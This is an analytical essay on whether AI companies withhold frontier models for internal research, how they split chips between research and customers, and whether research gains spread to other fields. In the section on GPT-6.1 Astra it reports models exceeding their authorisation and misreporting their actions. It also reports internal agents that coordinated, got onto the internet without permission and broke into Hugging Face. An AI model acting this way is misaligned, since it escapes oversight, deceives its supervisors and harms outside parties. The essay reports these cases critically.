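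### How the predictions have held up

Current figures don't show whether AI has automated more of AI research or of freelance work. AI leads about 26 percent of the research work at Anthropic, and AI agents complete 15.8 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But people supervise and correct the AI at Anthropic, while the freelance agents get no help, and Anthropic found no research tasks that AI does with so little human involvement. The freelance agents, however, start with a brief that already settles many of the questions a researcher has to answer. METR's time horizons are a fairer comparison because they apply the same measure to both kinds of skill.

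Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI would spread widely and visibly before it took over research. AI is now widely used. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), close to 53 percent of the population adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet. The disruptive waves of job automation that Erdil and Barnett expected are much less evident. Software is the clearest case of AI taking over most of a task, and AI companies were among the first to make that change. But Erdil and Barnett's central prediction concerns full automation of research, which no company has achieved. It could still prove right if research judgement is the last skill that AI systems acquire.

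Christiano was right that AI would become useful to researchers step by step. AI's share of Anthropic's code rose quickly, but over more than a year, so outsiders could follow the trend. He was also right about investment. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are spending more capital, relative to the size of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. There have not yet been trillions in revenue or growth of 19 percent a year. His forecast allows for both to come later, but AI research is already well on its way to being automated without them.

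Yudkowsky was right that AI could advance a long way while world output stayed near its trend, but wrong to doubt that AI would automate research gradually. His explanation for the slow economic effects is also incomplete. Regulation doesn't prevent AI agents from doing the projects in the Remote Labor Index, yet the best agent still failed at about five out of six. AI's effect on work like this was limited mainly by what the systems could do. Inertia better explains why little has changed in tasks like those in GDPval, where AI matches experts, although this is also partly because the test's tasks are tidier than real work.

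Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Epoch AI's February article gives even odds that AI can rebuild the web page by late 2027, publish the article by mid-2028 and write it by about the end of 2028. If both forecasts are right, AI systems will become able to run a months-long research project at about the same time as they become able to move an article between two websites. AI companies would then probably automate their research before most offices automated their work, because they could use the new systems as soon as they were ready.

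## Would a company keep its strongest system for its own research?

An AI company may want to keep a new system for its own research instead of releasing it, partly because chips are scarce. While a chip is processing customers' requests, it can't run experiments, train the next model or run an automated researcher.

A company decides who may use its best model separately from how to use its chips. It could keep the model to itself while devoting most of its chips to serving an older one, or release the model but allocate few chips to running it for customers.

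### How companies divide their chips

The most detailed public breakdown of an AI company's compute spending is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training that year and $1.8 billion on inference, so about 74 percent went to developing models. Epoch AI had to assume that OpenAI's accounts spread the cost of research compute over two years, but assuming three years would raise the share only to 77 percent. A bigger uncertainty is that the figures leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models for its own products. If Microsoft spent as much on this as OpenAI spent on inference, the share for research and training would fall to 58 percent.

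The balance then seems to have shifted towards customers. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on research compute at about $9 billion for 2025, and media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put OpenAI's total spending on cloud compute at $16 billion. Research would then make up 56 percent of the total, although the two figures come from different sources and may not match exactly. OpenAI's research spending still nearly doubled because the total grew so fast.

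Within the research budget, automated researchers compete with experiments for chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an essay from about the start of 2025, argued that a company should run no AI researchers until their ideas were better than those of its best people, because experiments were the scarcer input. Companies have not waited that long: OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026), the announcement of that model, reported that the share of research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. People still chose most of the ideas, so AI labour's work in writing and debugging code was evidently enough to justify the chips it used.

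We can infer little from the 100-fold figure about how many chips this work uses. The starting share can't have been above 1 percent, or a 100-fold rise would have taken it past 100 percent, but it could have been far lower. A starting share of 0.1 percent would have risen to 10 percent, and one of 0.01 percent to only 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues list the division of research spending among people, experiments and AI labour as one of the biggest unknowns in the subject.

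The cost of using inference for research can also be estimated from the prices customers pay. At those prices, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of inference a day by mid-August 2026, and the heaviest tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million for each of the heaviest users. If customers would have bought the same inference, OpenAI gave up roughly that much in sales.

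### A worked example

Suppose Larch, the invented company from earlier sections, has just finished a new model. Larch spends $10 billion a year on chips and $2.5 billion on everything else. Each 1 percent of its chips earns $250 million a year running the old model for customers, and would earn $300 million running the new one.

Larch also needs to know how much faster its research would go with more chips. Inference Magazine quotes a guess by a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team that ten times the compute would make the programme about five times as fast. By that guess, doubling research compute would make research about 1.6 times as fast (2^0.7, since 10^0.7 is about 5).

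| Larch's choice | Chips on research | Yearly revenue | Yearly result | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the new model | 50 percent | $15 billion | $2.5 billion profit | 1 |
| Keep the new model inside and sell the old one | 50 percent | $12.5 billion | Breaks even | 1 |
| Keep the new model inside and sell less of the old one | 80 percent | $5 billion | $7.5 billion loss | 1.4 |
| Sell nothing | 100 percent | None | $12.5 billion loss | 1.6 |

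Withholding the new model costs Larch $2.5 billion a year but doesn't speed up its research, because its staff can use the model either way. In return, Larch gets secrecy or protection from misuse. To speed up its research, Larch would have to move chips away from customers, which costs much more. If it sells nothing for a year, it makes about 19 months of progress in 12 months and loses $12.5 billion.

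Selling also pays for more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If Larch grew that fast and kept half its chips on research, its research compute would double in six months. It would then have as much as if it had stopped selling, moved all its chips to research and been unable to buy more. After a year it would have twice that amount. So a company that can keep expanding would get ahead for a few months at most by taking chips from customers.

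A few months could be enough if research were fully automated and speeding up. The guess about Gemini also dates from a time when people did the research and chips only ran their experiments. Once chips also run AI researchers, extra compute could speed up research by more than is assumed in the table. The case for moving chips into research therefore gets stronger as AI systems get better at research.

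### What sales pay for

At the end of 2026, neither of the two leading independent companies could easily have done without customers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so sales covered just under half of its costs of about $20.9 billion. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue, about $50 billion, had hardly changed in two months.

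Investors cover the rest because they expect much larger sales later. Anthropic went public on 19 November in what the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes as the largest public offering on record. The company offered about $81 billion of shares and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day. If OpenAI had no sales, even $81 billion would cover its costs at the third-quarter level for slightly less than a year. A company might take the risk of forgoing sales if it expected to finish automating its research within that time, but it could run out of money if it was unsure whether the work would take one year or four.

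Chips are also hard to get at short notice. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen by about 30 percent during 2026. It also reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent one entire data centre and part of another from its competitor xAI, for up to $15 billion a year. Without revenue from customers, a company would have trouble outbidding its competitors for chips.

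A company that delays releasing its best system also risks losing sales to rivals. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which came within a point of Fable 5 on a broad index of AI ability (58.9 against 59.9) at about half the cost, by OpenAI's account. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back until July, its best model on general sale would have been an older Claude that scored 55.7, clearly behind Sol.

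Besides revenue, a release brings a company growing use and the chance to learn from it. OpenAI found that people on individual plans sent about 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried about twice as many kinds of task. A company that releases late loses some of this growth and learning. OpenAI says it starts with conservative safeguards and adjusts them after release, when new kinds of misuse come to light. A few thousand employees can find some of these problems, but they won't try everything that millions of users will.

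Internal use can also increase sales. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20 percent. If chips account for most of that cost, the same chips can serve up to 25 percent more customers. This added capacity offsets some of the compute that a company uses for AI labour.

### Secrecy without withholding

A released model helps competitors, who can study its answers and use it for their own research. Most research compute goes to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learned what worked could therefore reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost.

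Anthropic sold its Fable 5 model while denying rivals part of the benefit. The 319-page safety document released with the model disclosed that Anthropic would send some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling the user. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers objected, and that within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to make every such switch visible. Anthropic kept the restriction, saying that it did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine learning work and was partly meant to keep foreign adversaries from improving their AI.

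Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse. He wrote that if the aim was to slow recursive self-improvement, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. The leader would then stop pulling ahead. Under Anthropic's rule, the public can use a model for almost everything except the work that might let another company catch up. A public release therefore doesn't guarantee that AI research outside the company speeds up as much as research inside it.

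### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest case of a company withholding its best model is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff began using it on 24 February 2026, after the company spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage its internal systems. This was Anthropic's first such review. On 7 April it announced the model and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, could name only one earlier model initially withheld from the public entirely, OpenAI's GPT-2.

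The stated reason for not releasing the model was its skill at breaking into software. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic instead let launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with more than 40 other organisations, use the model to find and repair flaws in important software, and set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for that use (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so the best-connected outsiders got it not long after Anthropic's own staff.

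Anthropic's scaling policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, did not require it to withhold the model, and some people suspected that it lacked the chips to release it. Fortune (2026) reported that a draft announcement leaked in March described the model as expensive to run. OpenAI told investors that Anthropic was short of compute, according to Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*. This is weak evidence because OpenAI is a competitor and was talking to its own investors, but capacity was certainly tight by June. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks and planned to put it back when it had enough capacity, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026).

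Both explanations could be true. The security risk was real, and with a shortage of chips, Anthropic would have given up less by delaying the release, since it couldn't have served many more customers anyway. Meanwhile, it was using Mythos Preview heavily for coding and for generating data. Whatever the reason for the delay, Anthropic had a stronger new tool for its own research than any available to the public.

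On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview but with stronger safeguards, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). That was 15 weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview and nine weeks after the April announcement. The US government then interrupted access by imposing export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic restored global access about two weeks later, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

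Anthropic's business kept growing while it withheld Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May, before Fable 5 came out. Revenue might have grown even faster if Mythos Preview had been on sale. But a company whose older models sell this well can afford to forgo sales of its best one for a few months.

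### GPT-6.1 Astra and the debate over internal use

OpenAI's case in September was different because the problem was the model's behaviour, not what customers might do with it. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, and people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without help. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

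OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns just as the company's revenue was levelling off, so commercial pressure does not always lead to a release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do and whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The loss was limited, though, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

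These faults also make a model poorly suited to internal use. An automated researcher that exceeds its authority or misreports what it did could spoil experiments, or cause more serious harm if it has access to the company's own systems. OpenAI had already had such trouble in the summer. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 of its internal agents, which were supposed to be taking separate hacking tests, coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

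When OpenAI restricts a model, the chips may go to other research rather than to customers. On 7 August it moved work on Astra into more secure research environments because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, compute for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Compute for the same kind of training on other models rose by 17 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop.

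By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They said that both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some employees thought the safety problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models.

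OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and that it had delayed the main training of a recent model to improve security.

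Anthropic's reply exposes a weakness in the case for internal-only use. Keeping a model inside the company stops outsiders from misusing it, but doesn't stop it from deceiving its supervisors, who would be relying on it to help build its successor. This leaves open whether a delay would be good for everyone else.

Mills mentions a compromise that some people favour, in which companies keep their most capable systems internal and give outsiders access through products for business, science or mathematics. A company could then earn money from a model without giving outsiders unrestricted access to it. If such products sold well, the company would no longer have a strong financial reason to release the model itself. Customers and research would still compete for chips, however, because the products need them to run.

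### A company with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence set out to avoid this competition. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its launch statement named a safe superintelligence as its only goal and only product, and Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company would do nothing else until it had built one. The founders reasoned that having no customers would free the company from short-term commercial pressure.

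In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever defended the plan partly by arguing that his company's disadvantage in resources for research was smaller than it looked. The company had raised about $3 billion, far less than its largest rivals, but he said the rivals spent much of their compute on serving customers and much of their researchers' effort on product features. OpenAI's figures only partly support him. Subtracting inference reduces its 2025 compute spending from $16 billion to about $9 billion, which is still three times what Safe Superintelligence had raised in total.

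Sutskever, the founder with the most freedom to keep a system private, had also become less sure about releasing nothing. He still saw value in staying out of the market, but said the plan might change because building superintelligence might take a long time, and because it might be important for people to see powerful AI at work, which they find hard to imagine from descriptions. Even if the company went straight for superintelligence, he now expected it to release the result gradually.

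### The gap between internal and public models

The waits that can be dated in 2026 mostly lasted weeks or a few months. The public waited 15 weeks for a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is indirect. OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher rose steeply in late July, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guessed that this was when staff got access to the model. If he is right, they had it for five or six weeks before its release in early September. OpenAI has said that its researchers used GPT-5.6 heavily during internal testing, producing more than twice as much text per person each day as they ever had with GPT-5.5.

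The gap at the end of November is harder to measure. An unreleased Claude model had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped with hundreds of other proofs. These results show that the companies had very capable systems that the public could not use, but not how far ahead those systems were at AI research or how long staff had been using them. The people who told Axios that the internal models were "far more powerful" gave no common scale for comparing them with public ones. If progress had sped up, a gap of a given number of months would also represent a larger difference in capability.

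Some of the difference may come from the software around a model and how long the model is run. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one set of reasoning puzzles from 13.3 to 38.3 percent by changing only the software that managed what information the model retained as it worked. A company can also run its own copies on a problem for far longer than most customers would pay for. It could therefore release its best model on the day it was finished and still have a stronger system for its own research.

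## Would progress in AI research carry over to other fields?

An AI company that automates its research will have systems that are very good at improving algorithms but may be no better than older ones at treating patients, running a factory or negotiating a contract. If their skills carry over to such work, a few months of hidden research could lead to a jump in almost everything AI can do. If not, the systems will be excellent at AI research but of little use to most employers.

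### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues separate these outcomes with a model in which better algorithms improve both narrow capabilities, which are useful in AI research, and broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so the research can keep speeding up regardless of how fast the broad ones improve.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency, *A*, rises by 1 percent. Let *a* be the percentage change that this makes directly to dA/dt, the speed at which efficiency rises. It is low when ideas are getting harder to find. Let *c* be the percentage rise in narrow capabilities, and let *b* be the percentage by which dA/dt increases for each 1 percent rise in those capabilities. Efficiency growth then accelerates if:

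a + b × c > 1

The threshold is 1 because the percentage growth rate of efficiency rises only when dA/dt grows faster than *A* itself.

For broad capabilities there is an extra condition. Let *q* be the percentage rise in broad capabilities when efficiency rises by 1 percent. Broad capabilities grow at *q* times the growth rate of efficiency, so if *q* shrinks fast enough, they slow down even while AI research accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues call the percentage change in *q* for each 1 percent rise in efficiency the superelasticity, written *s* here. Broad progress accelerates if:

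a + b × c + s > 1

For example, let *a* be 0.6 and *b* × *c* also be 0.6. The sum is 1.2, so each doubling of efficiency makes efficiency growth about 1.15 times as fast (2^0.2). After ten doublings, it is four times as fast as at the start. The pace of broad progress by then depends on *s*:

| Superelasticity, *s* | a + b × c + s | *q* after ten doublings | Pace of broad progress after ten doublings |
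|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | Unchanged | 4 times the starting pace |
| −0.1 | 1.1 | Half | 2 times |
| −0.2 | 1.0 | A quarter | The same |
| −0.3 | 0.9 | An eighth | Half |

With *s* at −0.3, algorithms improve four times as fast as before, but AI improves half as fast for people who use it for anything other than AI research. To people outside the company, AI progress would seem to have slowed.

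The superelasticity could be negative if larger training runs were enough to make AI better than people at optimising algorithms, while a lack of data held it back elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

Their best guess is that *s* is close to zero for AI capabilities as a whole. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by roughly the same amount each time training compute was multiplied by a given factor, across a very wide range of compute. The guess depends on better algorithms acting like extra compute, which the work by Gundlach and colleagues on large-scale training gives reason to doubt. The index is also built from tests, so skills that are hard to mark barely affect it. This means *s* could be near zero for the index and well below zero for running an insurer's claims department.

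Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that dividing acceleration into narrow and broad is a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration could plausibly cover many tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. It would then affect the economy, but very unevenly.

### Growth spurts

AI may not help equally with every part of AI research either. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, split evenly between two processes, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Halving the compute that process needs brings the total down to 75 units. Halving it again brings the total to 62.5, and a third halving brings it to 56.25. The savings shrink from 25 percent to 17 and then to 10, and the total can never fall below 50 because the other process still uses 50 units.

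Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a growth spurt. It can resume if AI starts to improve the process that is limiting progress. A spurt can also end because only limited improvement is possible. For example, if the programs that carry out a model's calculations use half of a chip's capacity, perfect programs would only double the speed.

They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model cheaper to run or getting better answers out of it. A new kind of network is harder to check, so designing one is likely to benefit less. OpenAI's 20 percent cut in serving costs, achieved with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, is an easily checked improvement. Such savings reach every customer, whatever their field, but don't make the model more capable, so an insurer would pay less for each claims letter without getting a better one.

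### The case for wide spillover

AI companies mostly build general models. The same training run teaches a model about programming, law and medicine, so a single method that lets the model learn more from each unit of compute should improve its performance in all three, as long as the training data covers them.

The largest spillover might come from better sample efficiency, which means learning from fewer examples. If a model needs 100,000 worked cases to learn a job, it can't learn that job from an insurer's records of 2,000 complicated claims. A method that needed only 1,000 cases would make this possible, both for the insurer and for thousands of other firms with small datasets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system built to raise test scores might discover such methods, including ones that let a model keep learning while people use it. Broad capabilities might then lag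 for a long time before catching up quickly.

Many people in AI expect progress in AI research to carry over to other fields. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), an essay that argues against this view, cites *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner describes data centres full of automated researchers improving their algorithms until they can solve robotics, drone warfare and everything else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within a decade.

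The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress has been progress in data, such as better filtering of training text and large purchases of specialised examples. If he is right, models improved mainly in the fields where the data improved, and a faster search for algorithms would do less for other fields. Reed cites Millidge, as do Cunningham and colleagues, who regard filtering as a one-time gain but think AI systems may be able to produce more of the specialised data themselves.

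### The Goodhart singularity

Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that this would quickly lead to superhuman ability in other fields. His paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An AI that improved itself in isolation would have only its own tests to aim at. Its scores would keep rising, but much of what it learned would fail outside the laboratory.

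He starts from the view that AI models become good at what they practise. Companies often add skills one at a time, using training environments, which are artificial tasks that are marked automatically. He cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, of one engineer spending a week on an environment that fixes a single weakness in a frontier model. If training on some tasks improved performance widely, he would expect AI companies to have shown this more convincingly by now.

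For most jobs, AI models have few examples of the work itself to train on. Programming is unusual because published code is the work itself, while text about other jobs mostly describes them or gives advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He notes that Claude can write convincingly about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

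Better sample efficiency would not help if the relevant data did not exist, because a model still needs examples to learn from. Simulation has two problems. First, automated researchers can't grade a simulated task properly unless they already know what success looks like. Automatic grading is unreliable even in programming, where project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test. Second, a simulation can't supply information that does not exist until people act. For example, nobody can look up how buyers will respond to a product that has never been on sale, and the buyers may not know either.

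Reed concludes that AI would have to spread through the economy before it could become superhuman at most things. A company working in private would not get the data it needed.

His argument is most convincing for work that depends on other people's choices, such as selling, negotiating or governing. It is weaker elsewhere because the data usually exists, though it is often hard to get. Hospitals, for example, have records of what doctors did and what happened to the patients. Automated researchers would also take over the week of human engineering that each environment requires. A thousand AI systems might build a thousand environments a week, although they would still have to tell the good ones from the bad.

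AI companies are also less isolated than the argument requires. They keep selling older models while they develop new ones, so they would start a research phase of several months with a large record of real use and could keep adding to it. Reed calls his claim about missing data partly a guess, and warns at the start that the essay is bombastic.

He also doubts that researchers in a data centre could perfect a method for learning on the job, because they would lack a varied set of real problems to test it on. They could partly test it, though, by leaving several fields out of a model's training and measuring how quickly the model learned them with the new method. If it learned all of them quickly, the method would probably work in other fields too, though perhaps not in those that differ most from anything the researchers have data for.

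Chan and colleagues describe a similar limit in less absolute terms. Internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked quickly and reliably, developers have got around this by letting models learn from their own successful attempts. How far AI progress carries over to other fields depends heavily on how many of them allow such checks.

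### Fields ranked by speed of feedback

The times below are rough orders of magnitude for a single attempt.

| Field | Sign that an attempt worked | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and software | A proof checker or a set of tests accepts it | Seconds to a day, on a computer |
| Cybersecurity | The attack gets into the system or recovers the key | Minutes to days, mostly on a computer |
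| Medical diagnosis | The answer matches the known cause of the illness | Minutes for old cases, weeks or more for new patients |
| Robotics | The robot completes the task | Seconds in simulation, minutes on a machine that can break |
| Laboratory biology | Cells or animals respond as predicted | Days to months, with staff and materials |
| New treatments | Patients do better than with existing care | Years, at great expense |

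On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 limits how far the number of primes below any given value can differ from a standard estimate. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had confirmed the steps with several proof checkers by the next day.

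According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge first explored an easier setting, then steered the work towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a key suggestion near the end.

The project also shows how uneven such abilities can be. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read. The result ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Computers can check whether a proof is valid far more reliably than they can check whether an explanation makes sense to a mathematician.

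The proof is weak evidence that progress carries over to distant fields, because mathematics is one of the subjects in which developers train models on the models' own successes. In September, Cunningham and colleagues had written that a narrow acceleration might, for example, solve old mathematical puzzles while progress in messier fields stayed sluggish. Reed's own argument also exempts text-only work.

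In cybersecurity, the result with the clearest date is in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a version of AES, a very widely used cipher, that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected systems in use.

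The two attacks took very different amounts of work to check. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up and much harder to verify. A machine-checked proof can help, but experts often still have to confirm that the proven theorem is the intended one.

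Mythos Preview is a general model, so these attacks are better evidence of carry-over than attacks by a specialised codebreaking system would be. But they required little carry-over, since codebreaking consists largely of mathematics and programming.

In medicine, the speed of feedback depends on the task. An AI system can practise diagnosis quickly, because developers can give it old cases and compare its answers with the recorded diagnoses. A simulated patient can also answer every question and return each test result immediately. Finding out whether a chosen treatment worked takes far longer.

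A high score on diagnosing old cases would be weak evidence that an AI system could improve treatment. If the developer had built the system for diagnosis, the score would also be weak evidence that progress in AI research carries over to medicine, because the skill might come from that specialized work rather than from general progress.

Robotics would be a stronger test of carry-over, because moving a body has little in common with writing text or code. If a general-purpose language model could control a simulated humanoid without any training aimed at robots, that would count against the view that each physical skill needs a specialised system. But a simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without harm, while every failure by a real one could damage it or injure someone nearby. A real robot that failed even one time in ten would also be of little use in a factory.

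### The December 2026 cryptography findings

Even if AI skills stayed narrow, they could affect people far outside the company. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged those responsible for the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to methods that resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA also told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, some widely used to secure websites. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

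A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the affected algorithms, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026).

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about cryptographic weaknesses that researchers at the two companies had separately found while testing unreleased models. The flaws had always existed in the underlying mathematics, but nobody had publicly reported them. They do not affect the new US standards for cryptography that resists quantum computers, and they are unrelated to the papers Anthropic had published on those newer methods a few days earlier. Both companies told the government promptly and are withholding their methods.

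The unreleased models had effects outside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the replacement of their own cryptography up from several years away to the first half of 2027. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined them in supporting a faster switch, Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026). A cryptographer told her that such a warning from the NSA was quite rare.

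This fits Reed's account of how AI learns, because a model can practise codebreaking without customers or markets. But it weakens his suggestion that policymakers may be paying too much attention to internal deployment. Banks, hospitals and governments all depend on a small number of cryptographic methods, so a model that is superhuman only at breaking them could still cause trouble for all of them. Chan and colleagues note that society will have more time to respond if AI becomes superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it becomes superhuman in general. In cryptography, the response already has to begin before companies release the models.

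Outsiders cannot easily judge how impressive the discovery was, because the algorithms and methods are secret. They cannot tell how much the researchers contributed, or whether the companies had trained the models specifically for codebreaking. But two separate findings do suggest that the ability came from progress that more than one company had made, rather than from a single lucky experiment.

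### Experiments and clinical trials

Replacing a cryptographic system takes months or years, but finding a flaw in it requires only thought and computation. Much of science also depends on physical processes. Chan and colleagues warn that even AI systems that are superhuman in all areas might not speed up technological progress much, because researchers would still have to run experiments, arrange supplies of specialised materials and comply with regulations.

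Suppose a new medicine takes ten years to develop: one year to design it, two for tests on cells and animals, six for patient trials and one for approval. These figures are invented, but the proportions are not unusual. If AI did all the design work in a day, the medicine would still take about nine years.

Better reasoning would help more by improving the choice of medicines to test. If AI's choices raised the share of candidates that succeed in trials from one in ten to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines. Each medicine would still take about nine years, so science would become much more productive, but patients would wait almost as long for any given medicine.

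Clinical trials are slow partly because of rules and paperwork, which governments could change, and partly because some facts take time or large numbers of people to observe. Finding out how many patients are alive five years after treatment takes five years. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 patients for a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. More intelligent researchers could suspect the side effect earlier, but they would still need patients to find out how common it was.

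Researchers can shorten some drug trials by measuring an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see how long patients survive. AI could search old trials for signs that predict survival well, but someone must first have followed enough patients for long enough to show that a sign is reliable. Simulating patients could also save time, but researchers have to compare the simulations with real patients before they can trust them, and a new kind of drug may affect the body in ways that no earlier patient has experienced.

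Amodei's forecast for biology allows for some of this delay. It fits 50 to 100 years of progress into ten, which is five to ten times the usual pace. That would be a very large change for medicine, but on the steeper projections for AI research, software progress would pass a tenfold speed-up in less than two years and keep accelerating.

AI research needs experiments too, but they run on chips that the company owns. They usually finish within hours or weeks, and a failed one harms nobody. In battery research, a chemistry calculation might identify a new material in an afternoon, but someone then has to make it, build it into a cell, and charge and discharge the cell a thousand times to see how it ages. At two cycles a day, that takes more than sixteen months. Engineers can run the cycles faster, but the battery then wears out in a different way, so they learn less about how it would last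 in a car.

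## How fast would the economy change after release?

An AI company can release a system in a day, but its customers need much longer to change how they work. In the research-first version of the Larch story, the insurer takes 18 months to reorganise its claims department, and it takes three years after the release for AI systems to do most office work at Larch's customers. Those figures are invented, and published estimates of how long the real change would take range from a few years to many decades.

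### Slow and fast adoption

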